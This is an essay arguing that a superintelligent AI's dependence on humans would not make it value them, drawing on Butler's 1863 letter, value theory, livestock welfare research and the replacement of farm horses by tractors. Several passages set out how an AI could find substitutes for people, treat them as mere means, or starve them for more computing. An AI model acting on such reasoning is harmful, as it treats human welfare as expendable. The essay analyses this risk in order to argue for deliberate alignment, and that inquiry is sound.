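# Why depending on other life does not imply valuing it

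## The argument from dependence to care, and what it leaves out

The argument from dependence is the claim that a powerful being will look after weaker ones because it needs them. People now make this claim about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. They say it would need human workers or the biosphere (all living things on Earth and the systems they form), and so would take care of them. The English author Samuel Butler made the same claim about the machinery of the steam age in a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, which printed it on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* had come out less than four years earlier. Butler was among the writers who began applying Darwin's ideas to technology almost as soon as the book appeared, according to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor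 and Dorin, 2018).

In his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler predicted that machines would one day outrank people, who would then be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He thought people would probably be better off that way. It was reasonable to suppose, he wrote, that the machines "will treat us kindly", since they would depend on us as we depend on "the lower animals". They would need humans to deliver their young, feed and repair them, and make new machines from their dead. He wrote that people on the whole treated horses, dogs, cattle and sheep with great kindness, and that eating meat had added more to animal happiness than it had taken away. Yet the letter ends with a call for war to the death against every machine. Much of it is a joke, and it is hard to know how far Butler believed the comforting part. In a later preface to his satirical novel *Erewhon*,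 he recalled that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. In the novel, the comforting argument is made by people whom the machines' chief enemy despises. They say humans have nothing to fear, but only as long as they stay profitable to the machines.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) collects several present-day arguments related to this one. The economics writer Noah Smith holds that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI outdid them at everything, because the total amount of AI is limited. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks that people's care for other people gives humans a lasting advantage over AI. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson says that people who remain indispensable "retain bargaining power". These are reasons to think that humans would stay needed, but Butler also wanted to infer that humans would therefore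 be treated kindly.

### The argument in steps

Call the stronger party A and the weaker party B. Then:

1. A needs something that B contributes.
2. A wants to achieve its own goals.
3. So A has a reason to keep the contribution coming.
4. So A will keep B, treat B well, and value B.

A depends on B when A would achieve less of what it wants if B stopped contributing. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) defined dependence by how much A wants the goals that B controls and how easily A could reach them some other way. A substitute is anything that supplies the same contribution as B, so that A can drop B.

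Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, more or less by the meaning of the words. If the contribution serves A's goals, it has instrumental value for A, meaning value as a means to something else. Anyone who wants the goal has a reason to secure the means. This conclusion is modest, because A may have stronger reasons on the other side, or may not know that the reason exists. Langton (2007) points out in *Objective and Unconditioned Value* that penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone discovered its powers.

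Step 4 does not follow. G. E. Moore described the general mistake in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* (1903), the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica*. He thought the assumption that "what is necessary must have intrinsic value" was one of two almost universal mistakes in ethics. The argument from dependence has four gaps, and a different fact would close each of them.

One gap in the argument is that we can need what something contributes without needing the contributor. A commuter who needs to reach the office can sell the car when a train line opens. In a passage about something else, Butler suggested that clocks might one day go extinct "like the earlier saurians" once everybody used a watch. People would need to know the time as much as ever, but that need would not keep clocks in use.

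Even if A has no substitute for B's kind, A may not need every member of that kind. Butler asked his readers to imagine that every animal in Great Britain except man died, with all foreign trade cut off. He said the loss of human life would be fearful. No doubt it would, but his test measures the value of all the animals together, rather than their marginal value, which is the value of one more or one fewer. A farmer who would be ruined without a flock can still spare one sheep. Similarly, an AI that could not keep running without human technicians might need, say, fifty thousand of them, and that need would not protect the other eight billion people.

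Even if A needs B itself, and not just some supplier, B's existence and output are different from B's welfare, which is how well B's life goes for B. A landlord who lives on the rent needs the tenant to stay and pay, but can leave the bedroom damp. A's need gives it a reason to attend to B's welfare only so far as B contributes less when B fares worse. Butler conflated production with welfare when he wrote that people give their animals "whatever experience teaches us to be best for them". Farmers mostly learn from experience what is best for the yield, and the way livestock are kept makes it doubtful that this is also best for the animals.

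Dependence can also be temporary. A student pays a tutor until the exam and stops the week after. Butler himself wrote that the machines depend on man for the continuance of their species "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed", and added that developing them is in man's own interest. Moore argued that a claim that something is good as a means will often be true only in certain periods of history, whereas a claim that something is good in itself is true at all times if it is true at all. Mohseni notes that mutualisms, relationships that benefit both species, often break down when one partner stops needing the other. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) tested Butler's conjecture with an evolutionary model and found that it holds under certain conditions, though it may hold only temporarily.

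A also doesn't have to wait for its need for B to end by itself. Depending on B is risky because the supply may fail, and the more A needs what B contributes, the more valuable a second source becomes. A's need therefore gives it a reason both to protect B and to look for a way to do without B.

The last gap in the argument is between protecting something and caring about it. A driver can change the oil on time and feel nothing for the engine. To value B for its own sake is to want B to exist or fare well apart from any use B has, and good maintenance is poor evidence of that. In Mohseni's formal model, an AI may give humans resources to pay for what they provide, or because it gives weight to how well they do, and only the second motive counts as care. A bystander might not be able to tell which motive the AI had until humans no longer had anything to sell.

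Good treatment can also come from leverage, the power to withhold something another party needs or to punish it. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2010) reports a talk in which Joshua Fox described a merely instrumental benevolence, where one party behaves well because others can monitor, punish and reward it. Fox doubted that humans could do this to a superintelligence, and used people's treatment of horses to show the limits of relying on such benevolence. Cannon replied that Fox's view was too narrow, since the animal rights movement was gaining influence.

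Something can be needed without having leverage. The two often go together in working life, where train drivers can strike if a city needs them. But plants and algae can't withhold the oxygen they make, even though people would suffocate without it. So we can't infer much about how B will fare just from the fact that A depends on B. We also need to know what exactly A needs, whether a substitute exists, whether B can withhold its contribution, and what happens when the need ends.

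### Instrumental and final, extrinsic and intrinsic

Many authors use "intrinsic value" as the opposite of "instrumental value". Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argues that this mixes up two different contrasts. One is about how people value a thing, which may be for its own sake (final value) or as a means to something else (instrumental value). The other is about where a thing's goodness comes from, which may be the thing itself (intrinsic value) or some other source (extrinsic value).

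If "extrinsic" and "instrumental" meant the same, anything whose goodness depended on something outside it would be good only as a means, including everything that is good because somebody enjoys it. Korsgaard separates the two because she wants to allow that people can value a thing as an end even when its goodness comes from their interest in it. Langton accepts both of Korsgaard's distinctions, between intrinsic and extrinsic value and between ends and means, and adds to them. A man may value his wedding ring for its association with his marriage, rather than for itself or for its effects. Her other examples are relevant to dependence because they show that how someone values a thing can differ from the value it has. The miser values money for its own sake, though money is good only for what it buys. The schemer treats a person as a mere means, though the person has value in herself. A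 child loves a tattered teddy bear that is worth nothing.

The scheming AI is the most important case here. Even if human beings have intrinsic value, in the strongest sense any philosopher has given the phrase, it does not follow that an AI values them. What an AI values is a fact about the AI, so the inference needs a further premise about how the AI responds to truths about human worth.

This literature also offers some encouragement to people who hope that an AI might care about humans. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen defend the view that a thing can have value for its own sake because of its relation to something else. Their examples include a wilderness valuable for being untouched by humans and a dress valuable because it belonged to Princess Diana. They resist the objection that the dress is really a means to an indirect connection with a famous person.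 If they are right, an AI could value humans for their own sake because humans made it, and it would still have that reason after it stopped needing them, because humans would still have made it.

*Buying into conservation*, a 2009 article by Justus, Colyvan and colleagues on how to justify protecting species, uses "instrumental" more broadly, for any value that depends on valuers. This includes existence value, which a thing has merely because someone values its continued existence. On this usage, a woman who wants whales to go on existing, though she will never see or use one, gives them instrumental value. In Korsgaard's terms, she values them as an end. The disagreement is partly about words, as the article acknowledges, but anyone who reads that conservation should rest on instrumental value needs to know which sense is meant. The narrower sense, value as a means, is the one that matters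 for the argument from dependence.

### What would rescue the argument

An invalid argument can usually be mended with another premise. Two candidates suggest themselves, and they save different parts of step 4.

The more ambitious premise is that beings that live off others come to value them. This is a claim about psychology, and for humans it is sometimes true. The miser comes to value even coins. But being valued may not do the valued thing much good, because wanting something to exist is different from wanting it to fare well. A collector may love butterflies and still pin them to a board. The argument must also explain why whatever turns use into attachment in humans should operate in an AI too. Cannon thinks something like it might. He observes that human goals compete and shift with circumstances, and he doubts that a superintelligence could last if it were too inflexible to react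 to the pressures that made humans more benevolent. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, are more doubtful. They examine three routes by which greater intelligence might lead to better conduct: direct instrumental motives, lasting benevolent dispositions, and valuing human welfare intrinsically. They argue that, without deliberate design, each is either insufficient or unlikely to appear in a highly intelligent AI.

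The other premise is that the need is permanent and that only a thriving B can meet it. If A also knows this, and has nothing more important to gain by neglecting B, the first three gaps close. The fourth remains, since A would be looking after B in the way the driver looks after the engine. Someone might reasonably answer that permanent good treatment is all that anyone was asking for, whatever the motive. But the premise is very demanding. It requires that A need all of B, when A may need only a few, and that no substitute a superintelligence could invent would meet the need. Smith allows an exception to his argument about jobs. Mohseni reports him as saying that if energy can be turned into computing, it could be advantageous to starve humans in order to make more AI.

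An AI might still care about people even though this argument fails. If developers succeed at alignment, meaning that the AI's goals include what is good for humans, it would look after people whether or not it needed them. Fox and Shulman's doubts concern AI that nobody has deliberately designed to be benevolent. Cannon disputes several of Fox's steps but agrees that people should engineer benevolence into AI rather than wait for it to emerge. Being needed may not make people safer, either. Mohseni cites Barnett for the view that an AI which no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. This view has some merit, since a being that needs labour has a motive to force people to work.

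## Livestock, which people need and rarely value for itself

Butler's hope for kind machines rested on how people treated their animals in the 1860s. People now depend on far more animals than they did then, and most of them are chickens. According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), people slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, 1.85 per cent more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87 per cent. Faunalytics works for animal advocates, but its counts come from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). These counts exclude fish, which FAO measures by weight, and the male chicks that the egg industry kills, as Our World in Data notes in *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) puts 2024 output at 374 million tonnes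 of meat, 985 million tonnes of milk and 100 million tonnes of eggs.

Livestock also outweigh their wild counterparts. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts livestock and pets at 59 per cent of the weight of all mammals, humans at 36 per cent and wild mammals at 5 per cent. These shares come from a 2023 study that revised an earlier estimate by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018). The 2018 estimate for birds still stands, and it puts poultry at 71 per cent of the total. That share is uncertain because it relies on the geometric mean of two estimates for wild birds, 5 million tonnes and 24 million tonnes. Wild birds would make up 14 per cent of the total on the lower estimate and 44 per cent on the higher one, so poultry outweigh them in both cases.

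The wild mammal figure is also disputed. The original study put all wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes and livestock at about 630 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, where the researchers work. Santini's group used local population densities to estimate 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, which Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) call unreasonably high in *Reply to Santini et al*. Even if Santini's group is right, livestock outweigh those 158 species by more than ten to one.

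*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a study led by Lior Greenspoon, estimates that in the 1850s, shortly before Butler wrote, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. People and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half.

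So cattle and chickens have benefited greatly from people's dependence on them, if we measure by their numbers. People breed, feed and guard these animals for what they produce. But Butler said that people are kind to the animals they need, not just that they multiply them.

### The broiler chicken

A broiler is a chicken raised for meat. Its ancestor is the red jungle fowl of southern Asia, and for a long time the two were similar in size. Bennett, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere*, compared leg bones from 74 archaeological sites in London. From Roman times until about 1340, the bones of domestic chickens were about as wide as those of jungle fowl. The chicken bones grew wider until 1650 and then changed little until 1900.

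The big change came after the Second World War. In 1945 a competition called "Chicken of Tomorrow" set out to find meatier birds, and breeders crossed the winning lines to produce the first commercial broiler hybrids, according to the review *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*. The trade body for American producers has published averages that go back further. These are some of the rows in the National Chicken Council's *1925 to Present*:

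| Year | Age at market (days) | Live weight (pounds) | Pounds of feed per pound of chicken | Deaths before market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 112 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 18% |
| 1950 | 70 | 3.08 | 3.0 | 8% |
| 1975 | 56 | 3.76 | 2.1 | 5% |
| 2000 | 47 | 5.03 | 1.95 | 5% |
| 2009 | 47 | 5.59 | 1.92 | 4.1% |

Over these 84 years the birds came to weigh more than twice as much in less than half the time, on well under half the feed per pound. Better feed explains some of this, but breeding matters a great deal. *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* (2003) compared a commercial strain from 2001 with a strain left unselected since 1957. At 42 days the old strain averaged 539 grams on feed typical of 1957, while the modern strain averaged 2,672 grams. Breeders also changed the bird's shape. At five weeks, breast muscle makes up about 9 per cent of the body in a line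 unselected since the 1950s and nearly 18 per cent in a modern one.

Bennett and colleagues describe how chickens with this body live. A hatchery incubates the eggs for 21 days. Workers move the day-old chicks to a shed that may hold up to 50,000 birds, where machinery controls the temperature, humidity and light. Five to seven weeks later a lorry takes them to slaughter, whereas a red jungle fowl in captivity lives for three to eleven years.

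The fast growth strains the legs and the heart. As the breast gets heavier, the bird's centre of gravity shifts, and its legs have relatively less muscle to carry it. Bennett and colleagues report that broilers walk poorly and are often lame. One disorder that causes lameness, a failure of the shin bone to harden properly, is common in broilers, but nobody has reported it in a chicken bone from an archaeological site. The heart and lungs have not kept pace with the muscle they must supply with oxygen. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* explains that this mismatch can leave the blood short of oxygen and make birds prone to ascites, in which fluid collects in the belly. Another review, *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, cautions that rapid growth doesn't inevitably lead to heart failure.

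The last column of the table gives Butler some support. In 1925 nearly one chick in five died before market, and by 2009 only about one in 25 did. Farmers made this improvement because they needed the birds, and it presumably benefited the chicks that would otherwise have died young of disease. But in the 2003 experiment birds of the old strain died about half as often as modern ones, which suggests that the improvement came from housing, feed and medicine, and that the birds themselves became frailer. Farmers also need the birds to survive only briefly. Bennett and colleagues cite a study in which keeping broilers until nine weeks instead of five raised the death rate sevenfold, but a farmer who sells at six weeks loses nothing from those later deaths.

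The parents of broilers are a partial exception, because they have to live long enough to breed. They carry the same genes for fast growth, which conflicts with reproduction. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* describes how breeding companies deal with this by rationing the parents' feed. Needing the birds to live longer does lead people to hold back their growth, but the birds get less food than they would eat and very likely go hungry.

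Breeding chickens that grow more slowly is a gentler way to produce meat. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* models a higher-welfare broiler that takes 56 days to reach 2.2 kilograms, compared with 34 or 35 days for today's fast-growing birds. The slower bird needs 27 per cent more feed energy to reach that weight. A producer who needs only the meat therefore has a reason to choose the faster bird, even if the slower one would have a better life.

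### Rollin on the broken contract

Butler may have been right about his own time. The philosopher Bernard Rollin, who helped draft American laws protecting laboratory animals, thought farmers' self-interest once did protect livestock. In *Animal Rights as a Mainstream Phenomenon* (2011), he describes traditional husbandry as a roughly fair contract. The farmer kept animals in surroundings that suited their nature and gave them food in famine, protection from predators and help in giving birth. A farmer who did this badly lost animals or yield. A producer therefore "did well if and only if the animals did well", and society needed laws only against sadism and gross neglect.

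According to Rollin, people broke the contract after the Second World War out of concern for the food supply, not cruelty. Americans remembered hunger in the Depression, farmland and farm labour looked likely to run short, and officials wanted cheap and plentiful food. Universities renamed their departments of animal husbandry departments of animal science. Antibiotics, vaccines, hormones and air-handling machinery, which Rollin calls "technological sanders", made the new methods possible. Husbandry had meant putting square pegs in square holes, but sanders let a producer force the square peg into a round hole and still get meat or eggs. Rollin says that a nineteenth-century farmer who put 100,000 laying hens in cages in one building would have lost them all to disease within a month.

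We can put his point in terms of leverage. In the older system, a hen that was cold, sick or badly crowded laid fewer eggs or died, and the farmer had to deal with the cause to get the eggs back. Antibiotics and heated sheds let the farmer get the eggs back without dealing with the cause. People still needed eggs as much as before, but the hen's output no longer depended on how she fared, and that dependence had been her only leverage over the farmer. *Linking Animal Welfare and Antibiotic Use in Pig Farming*, a review, makes the related argument that stressful intensive housing makes pigs more susceptible to disease, and that reducing the stress would reduce the use of antibiotics.

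Large farms also have less reason to care about any single animal. In the early 1980s, a report by American agricultural scientists, known as the CAST report, treated productive animals as animals that were faring well. Rollin objected that productivity is a measure of the whole operation, so it can be high while individual animals fare badly. An egg farm can make more money by overcrowding its cages even though each hen is worse off. Feedlot cattle eat a rich diet with little roughage, which gives some of them liver abscesses. Some sicken and die, but the diet is still profitable across the herd. Rollin also tells a story, heard from a colleague, about a worker on a large pig farm that killed sick pigs because treating them individually cost too much. The worker cured them on his own time with his own medicine. His managers fired him for breaking company policy, and relented only when he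 proved that he had spent none of the company's money.

I would not say that every part of this history is right, and the table above gives one reason for doubt.

In 1925, when American farmers still kept chickens in the old way, they lost 18 per cent of them before market and evidently stayed in business. Farmers could therefore do well while many of their animals did badly, so it is too strong to say that farmers did well "if and only if" their animals did.

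Many people in the industry still see a link between good welfare and profit. In interviews with livestock leaders in several Asian countries for *The Benefits of Improving Animal Welfare from the Perspective of Livestock Stakeholders*, a Malaysian participant said that "happy birds make more money". Danish agricultural students, in *For the Sake of Production*, most often said that welfare matters because it improves productivity. In *Waiting for markets to change me*, an animal scientist in the Brazilian pig sector said that disregarding welfare still pays off financially, but another participant had no doubt that animals in good conditions produce more.

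Both opinions may be true of different welfare measures. Heat stress slows growth, so it pays to cool the shed. But in *Animal welfare and sustainability in pork production* (2026), a pilot study of North American pig farmers and veterinarians, one respondent said that pain medication is hard to justify without a direct financial return. A veterinarian said that producers adopt welfare measures mainly when there is an economic benefit. Giving pigs more room is good for them but often brings the farmer no clear or immediate gain.

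### How eating animals affects what people think of them

Perhaps the problem is commercial pressure on producers, and ordinary people who depend on animals for food feel more warmly towards them. Psychologists use the term "meat paradox" for the fact that most people care about animals and also eat them. One hypothesis is that people ease their discomfort by denying that the animals they eat have much of a mind.

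Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian ran an early test in 2010. According to the summary in *Animals Like Us*, eating meat lowered the moral standing people gave to animals, and indirectly lowered their belief that animals have the mental states needed to feel pain. Bastian and colleagues followed up with three studies in 2012. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the first two with a much larger sample in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*.

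In the first of the 2012 studies, 71 Australian students rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on mental capacities such as fear, pain, memory and planning, and said how willing they would be to eat each one. The more mental capacity they attributed to an animal, the less willing they were to eat it, with a correlation of −0.42 across the 32 species. Jacobs and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45. These correlations don't establish which belief or preference comes first, since people may simply prefer not to eat animals they already think are clever.

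The second study is more informative because the researchers varied the fate they described for each animal. They showed 66 meat-eating students pictures of a cow and a lamb. The caption said that one animal would move to another paddock and spend most of its time eating grass, and that the other would go to an abattoir and end up as meat in supermarkets. Students then rated what each animal could think and feel. They credited the animal bound for the abattoir with less of a mind, by an average of 0.40 standard deviations (d = 0.40). Jacobs and colleagues ran the same comparison online with American meat-eaters and found a smaller effect among the 959 they analysed (d = 0.30, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37).

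The finding has therefore replicated, but the effect is small. People told that a lamb would become chops rated its mind at 4.66 on average on the seven-point scale, compared with 4.81 for a lamb left to graze. When Jacobs and colleagues compared people instead of species, those who credited animals with more of a mind were only very slightly less willing to eat them (a correlation of −0.06). Earlier studies that used other methods to test the link between mind and edibility had mixed results. Ruby and Heine found that people felt more disgust at eating animals they thought intelligent, while Possidónio and colleagues, using a list weighted towards mammals and birds, found no link between edibility and the capacity to think or feel. The 2024 project did not include a replication of the third original study.

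Participants in the replication rated the grazing animal first and the food animal straight afterwards, so some of the drop might come from rating a second animal. The caption about meat also described killing and butchering, so a caption about a sheep kept for its wool would better test whether use alone makes people see less mind in an animal.

Even so, the experiments count against the idea that living off a creature tends to make people value it. If anything, eating animals seems to make people value them slightly less. The discomfort explanation also works only if people already care about animals, because someone who didn't care would feel no discomfort.

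### Welfare laws, and who asked for them

An obvious objection is that many people do care about livestock and have passed laws to protect them. In Britain, Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* (1964) attacked the new factory farms, and within about a year a government committee under the zoologist Rogers Brambell had reported on them. Rollin summarises the committee's view as follows: a farming system is unacceptable if it fails to meet the animals' needs and natures. Sweden's parliament voted in 1988 to phase out the main confinement systems. In the United States, the Humane Society backed referendums against battery cages for hens, crates for veal calves and stalls so narrow that a sow can't turn round. Rollin counted 2,100 animal welfare bills in American state legislatures in 2004 alone.

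These laws are evidence of care. A cage-free rule usually makes eggs more expensive, so people who vote for it accept a higher price for the sake of the hens. But this doesn't show that they care because they need the hens, and Rollin explains it differently. A century ago more than half of Americans worked at producing food, and the word "animal" would have made them think of a cow or a horse. By 2011 about 1.5 per cent did, and most people thought of a dog or a cat. Many leaders of the animal movement had come from campaigns for civil rights, feminism and labour. They took moral ideas developed for people and extended them to animals.

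People who made their living from livestock were mostly slower to change. Rollin thought American agriculture lagged far behind public concern, and complained that industry representatives treated welfare as a matter for "sound science" when the question was whether anyone ought to keep pigs in confinement at all. But some did change. In 2007 Rollin persuaded Smithfield, the world's largest pork producer, to phase out its sow crates, and in 2008 the Colorado Livestock Association joined the Humane Society in sponsoring a state law against sow stalls and veal crates. These producers may have been sincere, but Rollin also warns businesses that they lose their freedom to regulate themselves if they fail to keep up with public ethics, which would give even an indifferent producer a reason to agree.

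Most voters eat meat, so at least some of the pressure came from people who depended on the animals. But these voters have other things to eat, and a ban on cages costs a shopper much less than it costs an egg farmer. *What We Know about the Public's Level of Concern*, a review of research in developed countries, reports that people who enjoy eating meat show less moral concern for animals, and that women and people with more education, higher incomes or city homes tend to eat less meat and buy more welfare-friendly products. These are correlations, and plenty of farmers are fond of particular animals, but the findings give little reason to think that concern grows with need.

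Laws against cruelty can protect farm animals far less than pets. Rollin points out that these laws exempt standard agricultural practices, so a practice can be legal because it is common in the industry, even if it causes more suffering than anything a sadist does. People started legislating for farm animals when the farmer's need for them no longer ensured their protection, and Rollin thought this change in husbandry made new laws necessary.

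None of this protects an animal once nobody needs it. Egg producers kill male chicks because they will never lay, and they send hens to slaughter at about a year old, when younger hens would be more profitable. The same could happen to whole populations if people found a good substitute for meat. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* discusses one candidate, meat grown from cells in bioreactors, and cites estimates that it could free up to 99 per cent of the land now used for meat production. Some of that land might go back to wildlife, but it would be little use to broilers. Bennett and colleagues point out that these birds can't live without intensive human care. Many people would be glad to see the sheds go, and the chickens might be better off never hatching than living in them. But there would be far fewer chickens, because hardly anyone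 would pay to feed 22.7 billion birds whose meat and eggs they no longer wanted.

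## Working horses and what happened when engines replaced them

We know what people did with horses they no longer needed, though nobody knows for certain what they would do with billions of unneeded chickens. In 1863, when Butler offered people's kindness to horses as a reason to trust machines, American cities and farms could hardly have run without horses, but a century later they barely used them.

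### What stopped when the horses fell ill

In late September 1872, horses on farms outside Toronto began to cough, and vets diagnosed influenza. Over the next year the disease spread through southern Canada and the whole United States, and reached parts of Cuba, Mexico and Central America. Andrews (2025), in *Remembering and Forgetting the Great Horse Flu of 1872–1873*, estimates that it sickened 90 to 99 per cent of the horses, mules and donkeys in its path, and killed 1 to 4 per cent of those that caught it. Most survivors could work again after a few weeks' rest. The outbreak shows fairly well what horses contributed, because it briefly took away their work and little else.

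In *The Great Epizootic of 1872-73*, Kheraj used more than 480 newspaper stories and reports to trace the horse disease through 164 cities and towns. It spread by rail because people shipped horses that way, and it had similar effects wherever it arrived. Streetcars stopped running. Coal and crates piled up at the port of Montreal, and Boston's brick companies could not make deliveries. Prices rose, and newspapers accused the carters of extortion. Kheraj holds the outbreak partly responsible for the great fire in Boston that November, because the fire engines had no horses to pull them.

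Lazarus's *The Great Epizootic of 1872* reports that New York had about 70,000 horses and that its people took some 100 million horse-drawn trips a year. By the second week of the 1872 outbreak, only two of the fire department's 150 horses were healthy. New Yorkers brought in about fifty teams of oxen, ran steam engines on some of the streetcar lines, and harnessed men to streetcars at sixteen times the usual fare. None of these substitutes could do what the horses had done, and the oxen left as soon as the horses recovered.

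People in 1872 needed horses for pulling power over short distances and had no good substitute. An Iowa newspaper, the *Dubuque Herald*, called the horse "an indispensable agent in civilization". But this dependence didn't make people treat horses well. Early in the outbreak, some New York drivers kept sick animals at work, and Henry Bergh, the founder of the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, went through the streets taking unfit horses off the job. A writer in the *New York Herald* predicted that later generations would be shocked by the heartlessness of his own. Lazarus finds that such reflections disappeared along with the disease, while the number of horses in the city grew to 130,000 by 1900. Many lived in crowded stables, and Kheraj mentions an 1887 fire that killed 1,185 streetcar horses in one three-storey building.

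Sick horses could bring a city to a halt, but they had no leverage because they couldn't hold out for better treatment. When they recovered, they went back to the same work under the same conditions.

### From 26 million horses and mules to three million

Engines at first increased the demand for horses. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution who uses the horse as an analogy for humans under AI, points out that railways took over long-distance haulage but created so much traffic that people needed more horses for the short journeys at either end. Some people had predicted that canals, railways or bicycles would make horses obsolete, but this did not happen for decades.

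Horses and mules were just as important on farms. American farms had more than 24 million in 1910, or three or four per farm on average, according to White, in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that feeding one grown farm horse took about three acres of cropland. In 1915 Americans used about 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules, including 14 million acres for animals that did not live on farms.

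Olmstead and Rhode report that the number of horses and mules on US farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007) gives 26.5 million for 1915 and 3.1 million for 1960, a fall of 88 per cent. The 1959 agricultural census figure in USDA's *Horses and Mules* is close to Kilby's for 1960, at 2,955,256 on farms. The number of horses off farms fell much earlier, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, according to Olmstead and Rhode.

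The table sets Kilby's figures beside Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of how much of the pulling power on farms came from tractors.

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 97% |

At first, farmers mostly stopped breeding new horses, though many eventually sent their surplus animals to slaughter. Olmstead and Rhode explain the fall in breeding by the ratio of the price of a grown horse to the cost of raising a colt. When the ratio is below one, buying a grown horse costs less than raising one. They found that a lasting 10 per cent fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts per horse by roughly 7 to 9 per cent.

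Breeders reacted quickly. By the mid-1920s, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, which sire mules) in six important breeding states was typically less than a third of what it had been ten years earlier. In 1931, the USDA warned that breeders were producing only half the colts needed to replace the working animals that died. The average age of a farm horse or mule rose from about nine years in 1923 to more than twelve and a half in 1935.

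Slaughter became common in the late 1940s. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reports that federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000 horses and mules in 1940, equal to 6 per cent of that year's fall in numbers on farms. They slaughtered more than 357,000 in 1952, and by 1956 slaughter equalled 49 per cent of the year's fall. Most of the meat was fed to dogs and cats. His yearly figures add up to about 3.4 million animals slaughtered from 1940 to 1958, while the number on farms fell by about 11 million. Some horses must have been slaughtered at other plants, which these figures leave out. Even so, most of the decline probably came from animals that died and were not replaced.

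### What a horse has to earn

An owner who keeps a horse only for work has a reason to keep it as long as its work is worth more than its keep costs. The work is worth what the owner would lose without that horse. The cost includes feed, stabling and care, plus the value of whatever else the owner could have grown on the land that feeds it.

Suppose a farmer has four horses, and each costs $100 a year to keep (all figures here are invented). He needs all four only when he ploughs. White explains that ploughing often forced farmers to keep one or two more horses than they needed for the rest of the year. The fourth horse does $130 worth of work a year, $90 of it at the plough. The farmer is also fond of her and would pay $20 a year just to have her around. She is worth $150 a year to him, more than she costs, so he keeps her.

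Then he buys a tractor to do the ploughing. The horse's other work is still worth $40, and he still values her company at $20, but that totals only $60 a year, and keeping her costs $100, so he sells her. His feelings for her haven't changed, and he may be miserable about selling her. He would have kept her only if he had valued her company at more than $60 a year, three times as much as he did.

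*Machines Replaced Horses, Then People…*, a memoir in Gas Engine Magazine, describes a real sale of this kind. After the First World War, the writer's father bought a car and kept his carriage horses at pasture until his wife convinced him that he no longer needed them. He sold them to a dealer, knowing they would become pet food, and his child remembered it as a sad day in his life. His affection for the horses delayed their sale.

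The other three horses in my example are still needed for a while, because early tractors could plough but were too heavy and too low to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton. International Harvester's Farmall, which came out in the mid-1920s, could do both. Tractors replaced horses one task at a time, and in 1940 about four-fifths of American farms that had a tractor still had horses or mules.

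Tractors also made horses cheaper. By 1925 the price of a grown horse, adjusted for inflation, was less than half what it had been in 1915. Tractors helped farmers produce more crops, which lowered the price of feed, so a farmer who already had horses could afford to keep them longer. This protected the horses that were already alive but not the next generation, because horse prices were too low to make raising a colt profitable.

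The rule is only approximate. Csorba found that about two-thirds of the farms that worked horses or mules in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year, and probably not all of those animals did enough work to justify the cost of feeding them. Some farmers were probably sentimental, and others may not have got round to selling. Both gave the animals real protection, but this only delayed the decline.

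### How easily one thing can replace another

Economists often describe substitution with this formula:

Y = (aN^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, N is the quantity of whatever people currently depend on (here, horses), and K is the quantity of the alternative, such as engines. The number a, between 0 and 1, is N's weight in production, and ρ sets how well K can replace N. It's easier to think in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is higher when the two are easier to swap.

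Let a = 0.5, and suppose first that σ = 2, so that ρ = 0.5. The formula becomes Y = (0.5√N + 0.5√K)². With one unit of horses and one of engines, output is 1. If the horses disappear and the number of engines stays the same, output falls to 0.25. Increasing the engines to four units brings output back to 1, still without horses.

Now suppose that σ = 0.5, so that ρ = −1. The formula becomes Y = 2NK/(N + K). Output is again 1 when N and K are both 1, but it now falls to zero as the horses disappear, however many engines there are. With a tenth of a unit of horses, one unit of engines gives an output of about 0.18, and a thousand units give just under 0.2. Enough K can make up for losing all of N only if σ is greater than 1.

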